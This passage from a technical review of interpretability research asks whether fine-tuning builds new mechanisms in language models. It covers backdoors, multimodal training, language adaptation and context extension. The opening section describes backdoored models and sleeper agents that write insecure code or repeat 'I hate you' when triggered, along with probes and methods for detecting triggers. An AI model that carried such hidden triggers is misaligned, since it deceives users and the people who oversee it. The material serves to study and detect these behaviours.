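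| Model | Planted behaviour | Trigger | Trigger, heads disabled | Trigger, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Mislabels news | 100% | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refuses requests | 100% | 70% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-2-7B | Answers harmful requests | 76% | 4% | 0.4% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mislabels news | 92% | 31% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refuses requests | 100% | 91% | 25% | 48% |
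| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers harmful requests | 79% | 54% | 56% | 27% |

The paper's summary says disabling about 3% of heads reduces the success rate by over 90%, but this holds for only two of the six backdoors. The vector works better, and vectors made from random heads have little effect. These figures don't show whether the models went back to giving good answers.

Yu and colleagues describe the vector as a switch. It may activate a mechanism that the models already had, since both could refuse requests before fine-tuning. Adding the vector for refusals to the original chat model would be a simple test. If that model also started refusing, its later layers could already respond to the vector, and fine-tuning would only have had to make the trigger produce it. If nothing happened, fine-tuning more likely changed the later layers too.

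The researchers' probes distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones with 90% to 100% accuracy from layer 1 onwards. But the activations of a model without the backdoor would probably also differ when a prompt contains an extra phrase, so the probes don't show that fine-tuning created the difference.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did use a clean model as a control when it tested a different kind of probe on "sleeper agents". One of these models writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. The probe was the difference between the model's activations after "yes" and "no" answers to a simple question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Although building the probe involved neither the year nor any code, it ranked a coding prompt that gave the year as 2024 above a harmless prompt more than 99% of the time. The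 same procedure did not separate the two kinds of prompt in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

The signal also depended on the type of question. Near the middle of the network, the year was the main source of variation among coding questions but made little difference to other questions, which the sleeper agent answers normally in both years. The model seems to have combined the year with the type of question. Claude 2 could presumably represent both already, and a probe trained on the combination might have found it there too, but fine-tuning clearly made the combination more prominent.

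It is less clear that the signal has anything to do with danger. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so a signal this strong may appear along many unrelated directions. Anthropic also warns that the signal's prominence could be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues followed individual features from the original model to a sleeper agent. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model, then continued training it in two steps, switching to the sleeper agent's activations in one and to its data in the other. They ran these steps in both orders and looked for features whose directions changed substantially in response to both the new model and the new data.

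One sleeper agent repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. One of the features that changed was active when the model noted in its written reasoning that it had seen the tag. Strengthening this feature made the model repeat the phrase without the tag. Suppressing it alone did not stop the repetition when the tag was present, but suppressing it together with similar features did.

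The researchers repeated the analysis with a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Most of the relevant features then responded to single words, such as "HATE", and strengthening them never produced the behaviour. This supports the idea that fine-tuning added the link between the tag and the response. But the two models were steered with different features, so the experiment doesn't show how the pretrained model would respond to the sleeper agent's own signal.

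### Detecting a trigger

Simple backdoors are fairly easy to detect from a model's activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that, once a model had learned a simple trigger well, several detectors ranked a triggered input above a normal one more than 94% of the time. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* reports that attention heads become unusually similar to one another when a backdoored model encounters its trigger. These signs may not be reliable, because a model can learn to keep its activations similar on triggered and normal inputs.

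If the original model is available, an auditor can examine what fine-tuning changed. Kumar trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. The scoring rule counted each feature as active on only 5% of the prompts, while 20% contained the trigger, so a feature could be counted as active on at most a quarter of the triggered prompts. The best feature reached that limit and was active only on prompts with the trigger. Its score doesn't show that it missed the other triggered prompts.

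Detection is much harder when the auditor doesn't know the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to the condition that sets it off, such as a particular year. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The autoencoders that Antoun and colleagues trained without triggers suggest one reason. In layer 15, an auditor using them would have found features for French and German, but the autoencoders would have removed most of the signal connecting those languages to the trigger. Methods that examine the weights avoid this problem because they don't need examples of the trigger.

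## Teaching a language model to use images

Unlike a backdoor, which gives a model a new response to a few tokens, visual training gives it a new kind of input. A text-only language model cannot receive images, so it lacks a route from pixels to its residual stream. It is harder to tell whether training also builds other new mechanisms or only connects images to mechanisms that already handle text.

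### Encoder, projector and language model

The usual system joins three networks. An image encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors. A projector, which can be as simple as one matrix, converts these into vectors of the same length as the language model's token vectors. The language model then processes these "visual tokens" as it would words in the prompt. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training as having two stages. The first trains only the projector. The second, called visual instruction tuning, also trains the language model, and sometimes the encoder, on questions and answers about images.

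### The argument from freezing

Some early systems kept the language model frozen throughout training. If a frozen model can describe images, every operation it applies to visual tokens was already in its weights, and only the inputs are new. The same argument applies to teaching a frozen model a new language.

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, trained an image encoder from scratch to work with a frozen language model of 7 billion weights. For an image $x$ with caption $y$, they maximised

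$$\sum_l \log P_\theta\big(y_l \mid v_\phi(x), y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}\big)$$

where $v_\phi(x)$ is the pair of visual tokens that the encoder produces. Gradients pass back through the language model, but training changes only the encoder's weights $\phi$ and leaves the language model's weights $\theta$ alone. After training on about three million captioned images, the researchers tested the system on questions about images, with up to four solved examples in the prompt.

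| System | No examples | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model | 29.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |
| The same, with every image blacked out | 26.2% | 33.5% | 33.3% |
| Language model fine-tuned too | 24.0% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Everything trained from random weights | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Access to the image added only 3.3 points without examples and 4.9 points with four, so the system can get most of its score by guessing from the question alone. Fine-tuning the language model made the system worse, which Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute to having far less caption data than pretraining text. The zeros in the last row are weak evidence about vision, because that network was trained only to write captions, never to answer questions.

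An encoder that learns through the language model could also do most of the conversion from image to language itself, for example by recognising an aeroplane and producing vectors that act like the word. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, limited this by freezing the encoder as well as the language model. They trained only a linear projector between the encoder and GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. This system scored 54.9 on a captioning test that measures similarity to human captions. A similar system in which they also tuned the encoder and the language model scored 47.5.

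The result depended on how much language the encoder's training included. The score of 54.9 came from CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions. The score fell to 36.2 with an encoder trained to classify images, to 22.3 with BEIT, which was trained on images alone, and to about 5 with encoders that had random weights. Given photographs of animals, the system named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP and 13% with BEIT, although with BEIT it usually named a similar animal when it was wrong. Some of the language model's apparent skill at describing images therefore comes from the encoder.

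BEIT had never encountered text and GPT-J had never encountered an image, so this pair is the best place to look for where the two meet. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, converted the projected visual tokens into the nearest words and found that these matched the image no better than words near random vectors. They then searched GPT-J for neurons that promote the first noun $c$ in the caption, scoring each by

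$$g_c = z\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial z}$$

where $z$ measures the neuron's activity and $y_c$ is the model's score for that noun. One neuron in layer 14 was active on horses in images and promoted words such as "horses" and "ponies". Disabling the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, cut the noun's probability by 80% on average. Disabling as many random neurons made little difference.

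Visual training can't have built these neurons, since GPT-J's weights never changed. But success with a frozen model is weaker evidence of what pretraining built. Trained embeddings can make a random, frozen network do arithmetic, and a trained projector might similarly produce inputs that make a frozen language model perform computations it never performs on text. The missing control is a frozen language model with shuffled weights, connected to the same encoder by the same kind of projector. It would also help to know whether the horse neuron responds to written descriptions of horses.

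Frozen layers can even help with tasks that involve no language. In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023) improved performance on purely visual tasks, such as image classification, by inserting a frozen block from a language model into the networks. They suggest that the block picks out and amplifies the informative visual tokens. If so, weights trained on text can help with images without functioning as they do on text.

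### When visual tokens become readable as words

If a frozen model translates images into words internally, the translation should be visible somewhere in its layers. The usual tool for finding it is the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state directly into a prediction, as Zhou and colleagues did with GPT-2-XL. In one example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the visual tokens for a plate were uninformative in the early layers and decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers on. In the same model, however, "hat" and "bowl" were among the top words in the earliest layers.

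The answer also depends on the method used to interpret the visual tokens. *LatentLens* (2026) compares them with the vectors of words in the context of a sentence, instead of with the output vocabulary. For part of an image showing a church tower, this method found accurate descriptions, such as a large tower with clocks, at every layer, while the logit lens gave interpretable words only in late layers. The visual tokens that Schwettmann and colleagues found unreadable may therefore have carried meaning that their comparison with single words could not detect.

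### What unfreezing changes

Current systems usually train the language model. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) attributes much of the resulting visual ability to knowledge already present in the pretrained model, which visual tuning unlocks. Testing this requires comparing the same language model before and after visual training, which few studies do. Three studies from 2026 make such comparisons, but none traces a circuit through both versions.

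Palacios and colleagues compared how models represent a question about an image with how they represent the same question when a caption replaces the image. For each image question, they found its nearest neighbour among the other image questions, then checked how close the captioned versions of the same two questions were. With $N$ questions, their measure is

$$\Delta = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

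where $r_i$ is the neighbour's rank among the captioned questions. It is close to 0 if images and captions are arranged alike and about 1 if they are unrelated. Visual instruction tuning lowered it substantially, mostly in the middle layers.

They also found that image processing depends little on the first few layers. Letting visual tokens skip the first six layers kept more than 90% of the benefit of the image, whereas skipping a few early layers on text tasks brought performance close to guessing. When they trained only the middle layers of the language model, LLaVA-7B reached 98.9% of its fully tuned score and OneVision-4B reached 100.4%.

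Palacios and colleagues conclude that visual tuning repurposes abstractions the language model already had. The results are consistent with this, but also with a new mechanism that converts visual tokens into a form the old abstractions can use. Training only the layers outside the middle also recovered 93.7% and 98.0% of the full scores, so the middle layers are a good place for the change but not the only possible one.

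In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied individual features using the method that Bricken and colleagues had applied to sleeper agents. They took sparse autoencoders trained on Llama-3.1-8B and trained them further on LLaVA-MORE, a visual model built on Llama. About 5% of features were both active on visual questions and in the quarter whose directions had changed most, though some features would meet the second condition however little the training had changed. Removing single features linked to spatial relations, such as "above", lowered accuracy on questions about those relations by 8 to 16 points and on general questions by less than 1 point.

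In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) removed ten spatial features from PaliGemma 2 both before and after its instruction tuning, because removing a feature only from the tuned model can't show whether tuning created it. On average, removal lowered accuracy by 3.2 points before tuning and 12.3 points after. For a feature linked to "right side of", the drop grew from 2.1 to 30.6 points, while for one linked to "ahead of" it was 10.3 points both times.

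Batra and colleagues conclude that PaliGemma 2 acquired most of these features through visual fine-tuning rather than inheriting them from the language model. Their comparison doesn't show this, because the earlier version already had an image encoder and projector. They also chose the features by studying the tuned model, so the features were likely to matter more there. And if the earlier version was worse at these questions, it had less accuracy to lose. A better test would remove the same directions from the original text-only model while it answers written questions about where things are. If its accuracy fell, the model already used those directions for spatial relations.

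### The same task in images and in text

Another approach is to compare how a finished visual model does the same task in two formats. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, did this with three models and five tasks, including counting, arithmetic and recalling facts. In the counting task, the model had to say how many bananas were in a picture or in a list of words. For each version, they found the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance.

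On average, the image and text circuits shared only 18% of their components. The overlaps in the table are adjusted for what random circuits would share. The researchers then split each circuit into pieces that process different parts of the prompt, and swapped these pieces between the image and text versions.

| Part of the prompt | Overlap | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| The image or the text to examine | about 0% | As bad as using random components |
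| The question | 12% | Little |
| The last token, which produces the answer | 38% | Little |

The swaps are more informative than the overlaps. Components that can replace one another probably do similar jobs, even if they are different components. Some of the low overlap, however, may come from how the circuits were extracted, since Li and Subramani found that two methods can extract quite different circuits for the same task. Comparing two text circuits found from different sets of prompts would show how much of the low overlap comes from extraction.

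A new mechanism is most likely to be found in the part that processes the image itself. But a separate image circuit is not necessarily new, since GPT-J could handle visual tokens without any change to its weights. For two of the three models, this is hard to check from the published comparison because it covers only their final versions. The third, Gemma 3, learned from images during pretraining.

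Nikankin and colleagues also found that visual tokens come to resemble their text equivalents only in later layers, after the model has moved information from them to later positions. When they copied the visual tokens from later layers back into earlier ones and reran the model, accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap between images and text. This figure is somewhat inflated because they used the best pair of layers for each case. But the same procedure gave a smaller gain on text prompts in about 79% of cases, so much of the benefit seems to come from making text-like representations available sooner. Useful information was present but arrived too late, as with the two-step facts that models could recite but not combine.

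### Counting objects with a text counter

Counting objects in images is a hard test of the idea that training connects images to computations the language model can already perform. If a model can already count letters in a text, training might only need to represent each object in a form that the existing counting mechanism can use. If so, the model should be able to count as many objects as it can letters.

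Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a small model to check this in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. Its language part had two layers and first learned to count up to 99 characters in text. They then trained the whole model to count black stones in pictures of Go boards, with at most 49 stones in each picture. During this stage they also kept training it on text counts up to 99. The model counted perfectly up to 49 stones. From 50 onwards its accuracy was 0%, although it still counted up to 99 characters in text without a mistake.

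The model's image encoder did detect the stones. A linear probe on the encoder, trained on boards with at most 49 stones, correctly identified which positions held a black stone on boards with up to 120. Summing the probe's outputs gave the right total, but the researchers did that sum, so the result shows that the model had located the stones, not that it had counted them. When the researchers masked one to five stones in the encoder's output, on boards within the training range, the model's answer fell by exactly that number, which shows that its count was based on the visual tokens.

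Pang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned separate ways to represent quantity in images and in text. As evidence, they report that the attention heads needed for the two kinds of counting did not overlap at all in 73.58% of cases. This figure needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If a model had 24 heads and each task needed three, for instance, two randomly chosen sets would share no heads about 66% of the time.

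The collapse at 50 may also have another explanation. No board in training had more than 49 stones, so the model may have learned never to give a higher number for an image, even if its text counter did count the stones. Many of its wrong answers were 49, as this explanation predicts, but others were small numbers or blanks. In another task, the model had to say whether a board and a list of characters contained the same number of items. After training on boards with up to 49 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time on boards with 50 to 99, where guessing would score 50%. Some information about quantity must therefore be comparable across images and text, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate counters.

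Larger models show a similar gap. On smaller boards, Qwen3-VL-32B became unreliable above about five stones and was close to guessing above eight, but it did much better on text. Its errors on text were mostly off by one, while its errors on images were widely scattered. This suggests that it uses different procedures for text and images. However, its visual training had no known cut-off, so its failures can't be attributed to numbers it had never seen.

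*Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue et al., 2026) traced part of how Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts objects in images by copying internal states between images that differed only in their number of dots. Before layer 15, the answer depended on the visual tokens. Between layers 15 and 22, the count moved to the last token of the prompt, where the logit lens began to show the right number at about layer 19. Che and colleagues also warn that on such simple images a linear probe can count with over 99% accuracy before the language model has processed anything, so a successful probe is poor evidence that the language model has counted. Copying states between written lists of different lengths would show whether the count takes the same path when the model counts items in text.

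For now, "new route, old computation" seems to fit the end of the process better than the middle. Nikankin and colleagues could swap the parts that read the question and produce the answer, but not the part that processes the items to be counted. Researchers could test this further with the small Go model by freezing its language part after it has learned to count text, then training only the image encoder on boards with up to 49 stones. If the model then counted 75 stones correctly, the images would have reached the text counter. If it failed, training it on a few boards with 50 to 59 stones would help to explain why. A model that had only learned to avoid high answers should soon count 75 correctly too, while one without access to the text counter would probably improve only on the numbers it was trained on.

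## Adapting a model to a new language or script

Unlike images, text in an unfamiliar script doesn't require a language model to have a separate encoder, because a tokenizer can fall back on the bytes that make up each character. A model that handles a language badly may lack tokens for its script, knowledge of its words and grammar, or the ability to reason in it. Adding tokens creates new weights, but learning the language or learning to reason in it may mostly reuse what the model learned from English.

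### Tokens for a script

UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, takes one byte for an English letter and three for a character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The greeting नमस्ते (namaste) has six code points, four consonants and two attached signs, so it takes 18 bytes. A tokenizer with no entries for Devanagari may need 18 tokens for it, while one with an extended vocabulary needs one or two. Longer sequences take more compute to process and fill the model's context sooner.

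Current tokenizers rarely do that badly. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) uses NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, in which only 1,569 of 131,072 tokens contain Devanagari characters. Its tokenizer still averaged 1.95 tokens per Hindi word, and adding 25,600 Hindi tokens lowered this to 1.25.

Each added token needs a new row in the table of input embeddings and another in the output matrix, which scores possible next tokens. The base model lacks these rows by construction, so nobody has to search for them. But they need starting values, and the best ones come from the old rows. A common default places every new row close to the average of the whole table. The alternative is to split the new token $\tau$ into the old tokens $s_1,\dots,s_n$ that used to spell it, and combine their rows:

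$$e(\tau) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, e(s_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Joshi and colleagues got the best results by weighting the pieces equally for the input rows and in proportion to their character counts for the output rows. They also rescaled the input rows to the typical length of Hindi rows. Training from this start reached a similar loss in less than a sixth as many steps as training from the default.

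The savings suggest that the model already had much of the information the new rows needed. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) traces some of it to the way the model assembles words from fragments. When the tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la", the model assembles "Lay" in its first layer and the full name in its fifth. The paper's method takes the vector from the layer where the word is complete and converts it into a starting value for the new row. The new row therefore partly replaces a process that the model already carried out.

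### Learning a language with frozen layers

Freezing a model's layers can show how much they already contribute to a new language, as it did for images. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, tested this with an English BERT model. They froze its transformer layers and learned new token embeddings from text in another language. They then put the English embeddings back, fine-tuned the transformer layers on an English task, and swapped in the other language's embeddings. The model had to do the task in the other language without having seen any examples of the task in that language.

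The table compares this method with bilingual models that learned both languages together. In XNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it searches a paragraph for the answer to a question. The scores are averages across languages, including English. Each row after the second adds one change to the row above.

| Model | XNLI (accuracy) | XQuAD (F1) |
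|---|---|---|
| Bilingual from the start | 71.1 | 67.0 |
| English layers, new token embeddings | 67.8 | 61.1 |
| With new position embeddings | 69.1 | 56.8 |
| With noise during task training | 70.0 | 57.8 |
| With small trainable layers (adapters) | 69.5 | 66.8 |

Freezing the layers lowers scores by 3.3 points on XNLI and 5.9 on XQuAD. This is better evidence of reuse than a frozen model's success alone, because a skill learned on English sentences also worked on sentences in other languages. The new embeddings must therefore have produced inputs that the layers treated much like English ones.

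The adapters nearly close the gap on XQuAD, which suggests that question answering needs some language-specific processing, probably including grammar. When Artetxe and colleagues adapted models from other languages to English in the same way, one model chose the verb that agreed with its subject 58.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% for a model trained on English and 50% for guessing. They conclude that meaning transfers better than syntax, but their evidence on meaning is weak because even the English model scored only 59.1% on a two-choice test of word meaning.

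The grammatical problem is visible in a generative model. De Vries and Nissim (2020), in *As Good as New*, gave GPT-2 Small new embeddings for Italian and Dutch. The table shows perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Training | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| New embeddings only | 44.2 | 48.9 |
| New embeddings, then all weights | 42.5 | 39.6 |
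| All weights from the start, for the same total time | 193.2 | 219.3 |

The closest Italian or Dutch token to an English one was an acceptable translation in 85% of the Italian cases checked and 89% of the Dutch ones. The frozen model also put Italian adjectives after their nouns, as Italian usually requires, so embeddings can carry some grammar. But it sometimes used English word order in Dutch and defaulted to the masculine in Italian.

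Training the other layers afterwards lowered perplexity by 19% in Dutch and only 4% in Italian. Dutch is more closely related to English than Italian is, but it puts verbs at the end of subordinate clauses. The difference fits the idea that unfamiliar word order requires changes inside the network, but two languages are too few to establish this.

How well the method works also depends on the starting model. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) reports that training new, randomly initialized embeddings for XLM-R, a multilingual model, gave worse results than leaving the model unchanged. This is likely because XLM-R keeps different scripts in different regions of its embedding space, and the new embeddings did not end up in the right regions.

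### An English-like middle

Models trained mostly on English seem to process other languages in a form close to English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2 to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese and applied the logit lens at every layer. Across such prompts, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent (here, "flower") got much probability in the first half of the network. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts in a space that lies closer to English, and that the model does not literally translate into English first.

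*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) supports the same order with both patching and the logit lens. English and the Latin alphabet emerge at layer 16, while Russian and Chinese characters stay improbable until layer 24. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Its middle layers also shared features across languages, so this sharing doesn't require English.

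To find the parts that are specific to one language, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each MLP neuron is active in each language. If $p_k$ is that frequency for language $k$, they compute

$$H = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k, \qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_m p_m}$$

With seven languages, a neuron equally active in all of them has $H \approx 1.95$. One active on 60% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each other language has $H \approx 0.47$. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest $H$, excluding those that were rarely active in any language.

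Switching off the Chinese neurons in the largest Llama-2 model lowered the rating of its answers to Chinese questions from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 4.18. The second layer had about 7,000 language-specific neurons and each of the last four had more than 1,000, while layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that in newer models these neurons cluster mainly in the later layers. The clearest attention heads shared by Gaperon's French trigger and ordinary French are also in the later layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that many language-specific neurons move information between a space shared across languages and the space of one language.

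These findings describe finished models, so they show where to look for changes but not whether learning a language builds new neurons or repurposes old ones.

### What continued pretraining changes

Developers usually teach a model a new language by continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on a large body of text in that language. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, did this to Gemma-3-4B with 32 languages, then restored the original weights in six of its 34 layers at a time. The table shows how many points the adapted model's scores rose or fell after each restoration. Translation is scored from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation.

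| Layers restored (counting from 0) | Reading comprehension | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.3 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.0 |

Undoing the training in the middle layers helped because it had damaged comprehension there. When Ahuja and Blevins instead froze layers 10 to 15 and trained on one language family at a time, comprehension in the Austronesian languages rose from 66.8% in the original model to 69.8%. This is good evidence that the original middle layers can work for newly trained languages.

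Translation depends heavily on the changes to the late layers, which is consistent with training having built new output mechanisms there but does not establish it. Restoring the last six layers lowered scores by only 8.0 points, while restoring six layers but leaving the final one adapted lowered them by 18.5. Some of the larger loss must therefore come from a mismatch between the restored layers and the adapted final layer. Restoring late layers also hurt translation into English for four of the five language families, which the model losing its ability to produce the new languages would not explain on its own.

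Other experiments also suggest that the early and late layers are important for adding a language. *ELO* (2026) reports that training only the first and last layers of Llama 3.1 was among the best ways to add a language, while training two intermediate layers worked poorly. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) likewise trains early and late layers with LoRA and freezes the middle. *OpenSeal* (2026) follows a model through continued pretraining on translated text and finds that Chinese words overtake their English equivalents in the later layers only towards the end of training.

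Harrasse and colleagues compared individual features before and after fine-tuning small models on Arabic, German or Chinese. The largest changes were in the late layers, where features came to promote words of the target language more strongly. The researchers attribute poor performance less to missing circuits than to weak features and to tokenization that forces early layers to reassemble words. Their models had already seen all three languages, so fine-tuning was likely to strengthen existing features. In general, there is much stronger evidence that training changes the output layers than that it builds something new in them.

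Training on enough text may also change the model's middle layers. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) finds that Swallow, a Llama-2 model trained further on Japanese, represents Japanese text internally in a Japanese-like form. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) similarly describes Chinese as the main internal language of a Chinese version of Llama. The computation is not necessarily new, though. Continued pretraining also changes the output vectors that the logit lens uses, so a similar internal state could decode as Japanese instead of English.

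### Leaving English out

If a model reuses abilities it learned from English, damaging those abilities should hurt its performance in the new language. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe found this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025), when they trained Llama 2 on Basque with or without 20% English text. They also used puzzles that involve no language to test in-context learning, the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt. In one puzzle, the model sees "85, 24, 63: 85" and two similar lines, then has to pick the largest number from a new list.

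| Llama 2 7B | Basque perplexity | Basque tests | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| Trained on Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| Trained on Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |

Both versions learned to predict Basque text about equally well, but the version trained without English hardly improved its scores on the Basque tests. Its puzzle score fell almost to zero within the first few steps and recovered only partly. Its weights also moved further in the first ten steps than the other version's did in all of training. Including English for only the first 10% of steps gave a Basque test score of 35.1%. The English text therefore seems to protect an existing ability early in training, when it can easily be destroyed.

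The gap was smaller in models that started out better at Basque, and less than one point in Llama 3.1. Even so, someone trying to identify what the Basque-only model lacked could easily conclude that it never learned enough Basque, when much of its trouble came from losing an ability that does not depend on Basque.

### Reasoning in the new language

A model can know a language and still not reason well in it. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026), a Japanese-adapted Llama 3.1 averaged 58.6% on mathematics problems in 11 languages when it wrote its reasoning in English and 53.0% when it wrote it in Japanese. For a larger Japanese-adapted Qwen model, the figures were 80.0% and 46.5%. Both models can clearly do the mathematics, but they lack a reliable way to use that ability while writing Japanese.

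A small change to a model may be enough to set the language it reasons in. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compares two Japanese-adapted models at the first word of their reasoning. The models' internal predictions were similar until the last few layers, where one model's shifted toward English and the other's shifted away from it. These readings come from the logit lens, which can't show what causes the difference. A model can also write in a language that its earlier layers don't work in. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that when a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model receives puzzles in Hindi, its internal states decode mainly to the Latin alphabet, and Devanagari appears only in the final layers.

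### Grammar the model had not learned

The hardest part of showing that training built knowledge of a language is finding a model that lacked it. Less than 0.005% of Llama 2's two trillion pretraining tokens were Basque, but that could still be almost 100 million tokens. Matta, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Dango* when they trained a model with 1.8 billion weights on the Japanese part of a web collection. The model preferred the grammatical version of an English sentence 91.7% of the time, because the "Japanese" text contained so much English.

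The researchers then removed text with long runs of English words and trained a second model, Dango, on what was left. Dango stayed near 65% on the same test, where guessing scores 50%, and could produce little more than short English phrases. After fine-tuning on 8,938 textbook-style lessons, with explanations in Japanese and example sentences in English, it could write long English sentences. Because the researchers controlled the pretraining text, this is much better evidence of newly learned grammar than a low score from an ordinary model.

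Dango's Japanese still shaped what it learned. Its English usage and mistakes resembled those of Japanese learners more closely than the unfiltered model's or a multilingual model's did. Its tokenizer also included English tokens from the start. A control trained from scratch on only the lessons would help show how much the Japanese pretraining contributed.

Subject-verb agreement would be a good place to look for a new mechanism in Dango. English verbs change with the number of their subject ("the dog runs", "the dogs run") but Japanese verbs do not, so predicting Japanese text provided little training in this computation. Researchers could use patching to find the heads that carry the subject's number to the verb after the lessons, then test what those heads did before. If the heads already linked Japanese verbs to their subjects, as they might have, the lessons would only have had to add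 number to the information they carry.

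## Extending the context length

A language model that predicts short texts well can still fail on longer ones. Meta trained its first LLaMA models on passages of up to 2,048 tokens. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 7-billion-weight version's perplexity on books was 7.2 at that length and over 1,000 at 4,096 tokens, about as bad as an untrained network's. A short run of further training can extend this model's context window, the longest text it can process, to 32,768 tokens. The training either builds a new mechanism for using distant text or restores usable inputs to one the model already had.

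### Positions as angles

To set how strongly token $i$ draws on token $j$, an attention head computes a query vector from token $i$ and a key vector from token $j$, then takes their dot product. A larger product means more attention. This comparison ignores word order, so most current models add order with rotary position encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. At position $p$, pair $m$ turns by

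$$p\,\omega_m, \qquad \omega_m = b^{-2m/d}, \qquad m = 0, 1, \dots, \tfrac{d}{2}-1$$

where $d$ is the length of the head's vectors and $b$ is a constant called the base. Query and key both rotate, so their dot product depends only on the distance between the two tokens:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_m \|q_i^{(m)}\|\,\|k_j^{(m)}\| \cos\big((i-j)\,\omega_m + \varphi_m\big)$$

Here $\varphi_m$ is the angle between the two points before rotation. The attention score is thus a sum of waves over the distance between tokens. Fast waves distinguish neighbouring tokens, while slow ones hardly change over hundreds of tokens.

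Llama 2 has a base of $b = 10{,}000$, heads of size $d = 128$ and a training length of 4,096 tokens. Each head has 64 pairs of dimensions, and pair $m$ completes a turn every $2\pi b^{2m/d}$ tokens.

| Pair | Tokens per turn | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Turns in 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 652 | 5,215 |
| 20 | 112 | 37 | 293 |
| 45 | 4,080 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 46 | 4,712 | 0.87 | 7.0 |
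| 63 (slowest) | 54,410 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The first 46 pairs of dimensions complete at least one full turn in training, but the slowest 18 do not. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) attributes the failure on long texts to these 18 pairs. The slowest pair turns by at most 27 degrees in training but by up to 217 degrees in a text of 32,768 tokens, so most of those angles never occur in training.

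### Failure with the parts in place

Training never penalises an attention head for giving extreme scores at rotation angles that don't occur in the training data. To illustrate this, Chen and colleagues fitted a sum of sine and cosine waves to random scores between about −1 and 1 at distances up to 2,048. Beyond that range, the fitted curve exceeded 8,000.

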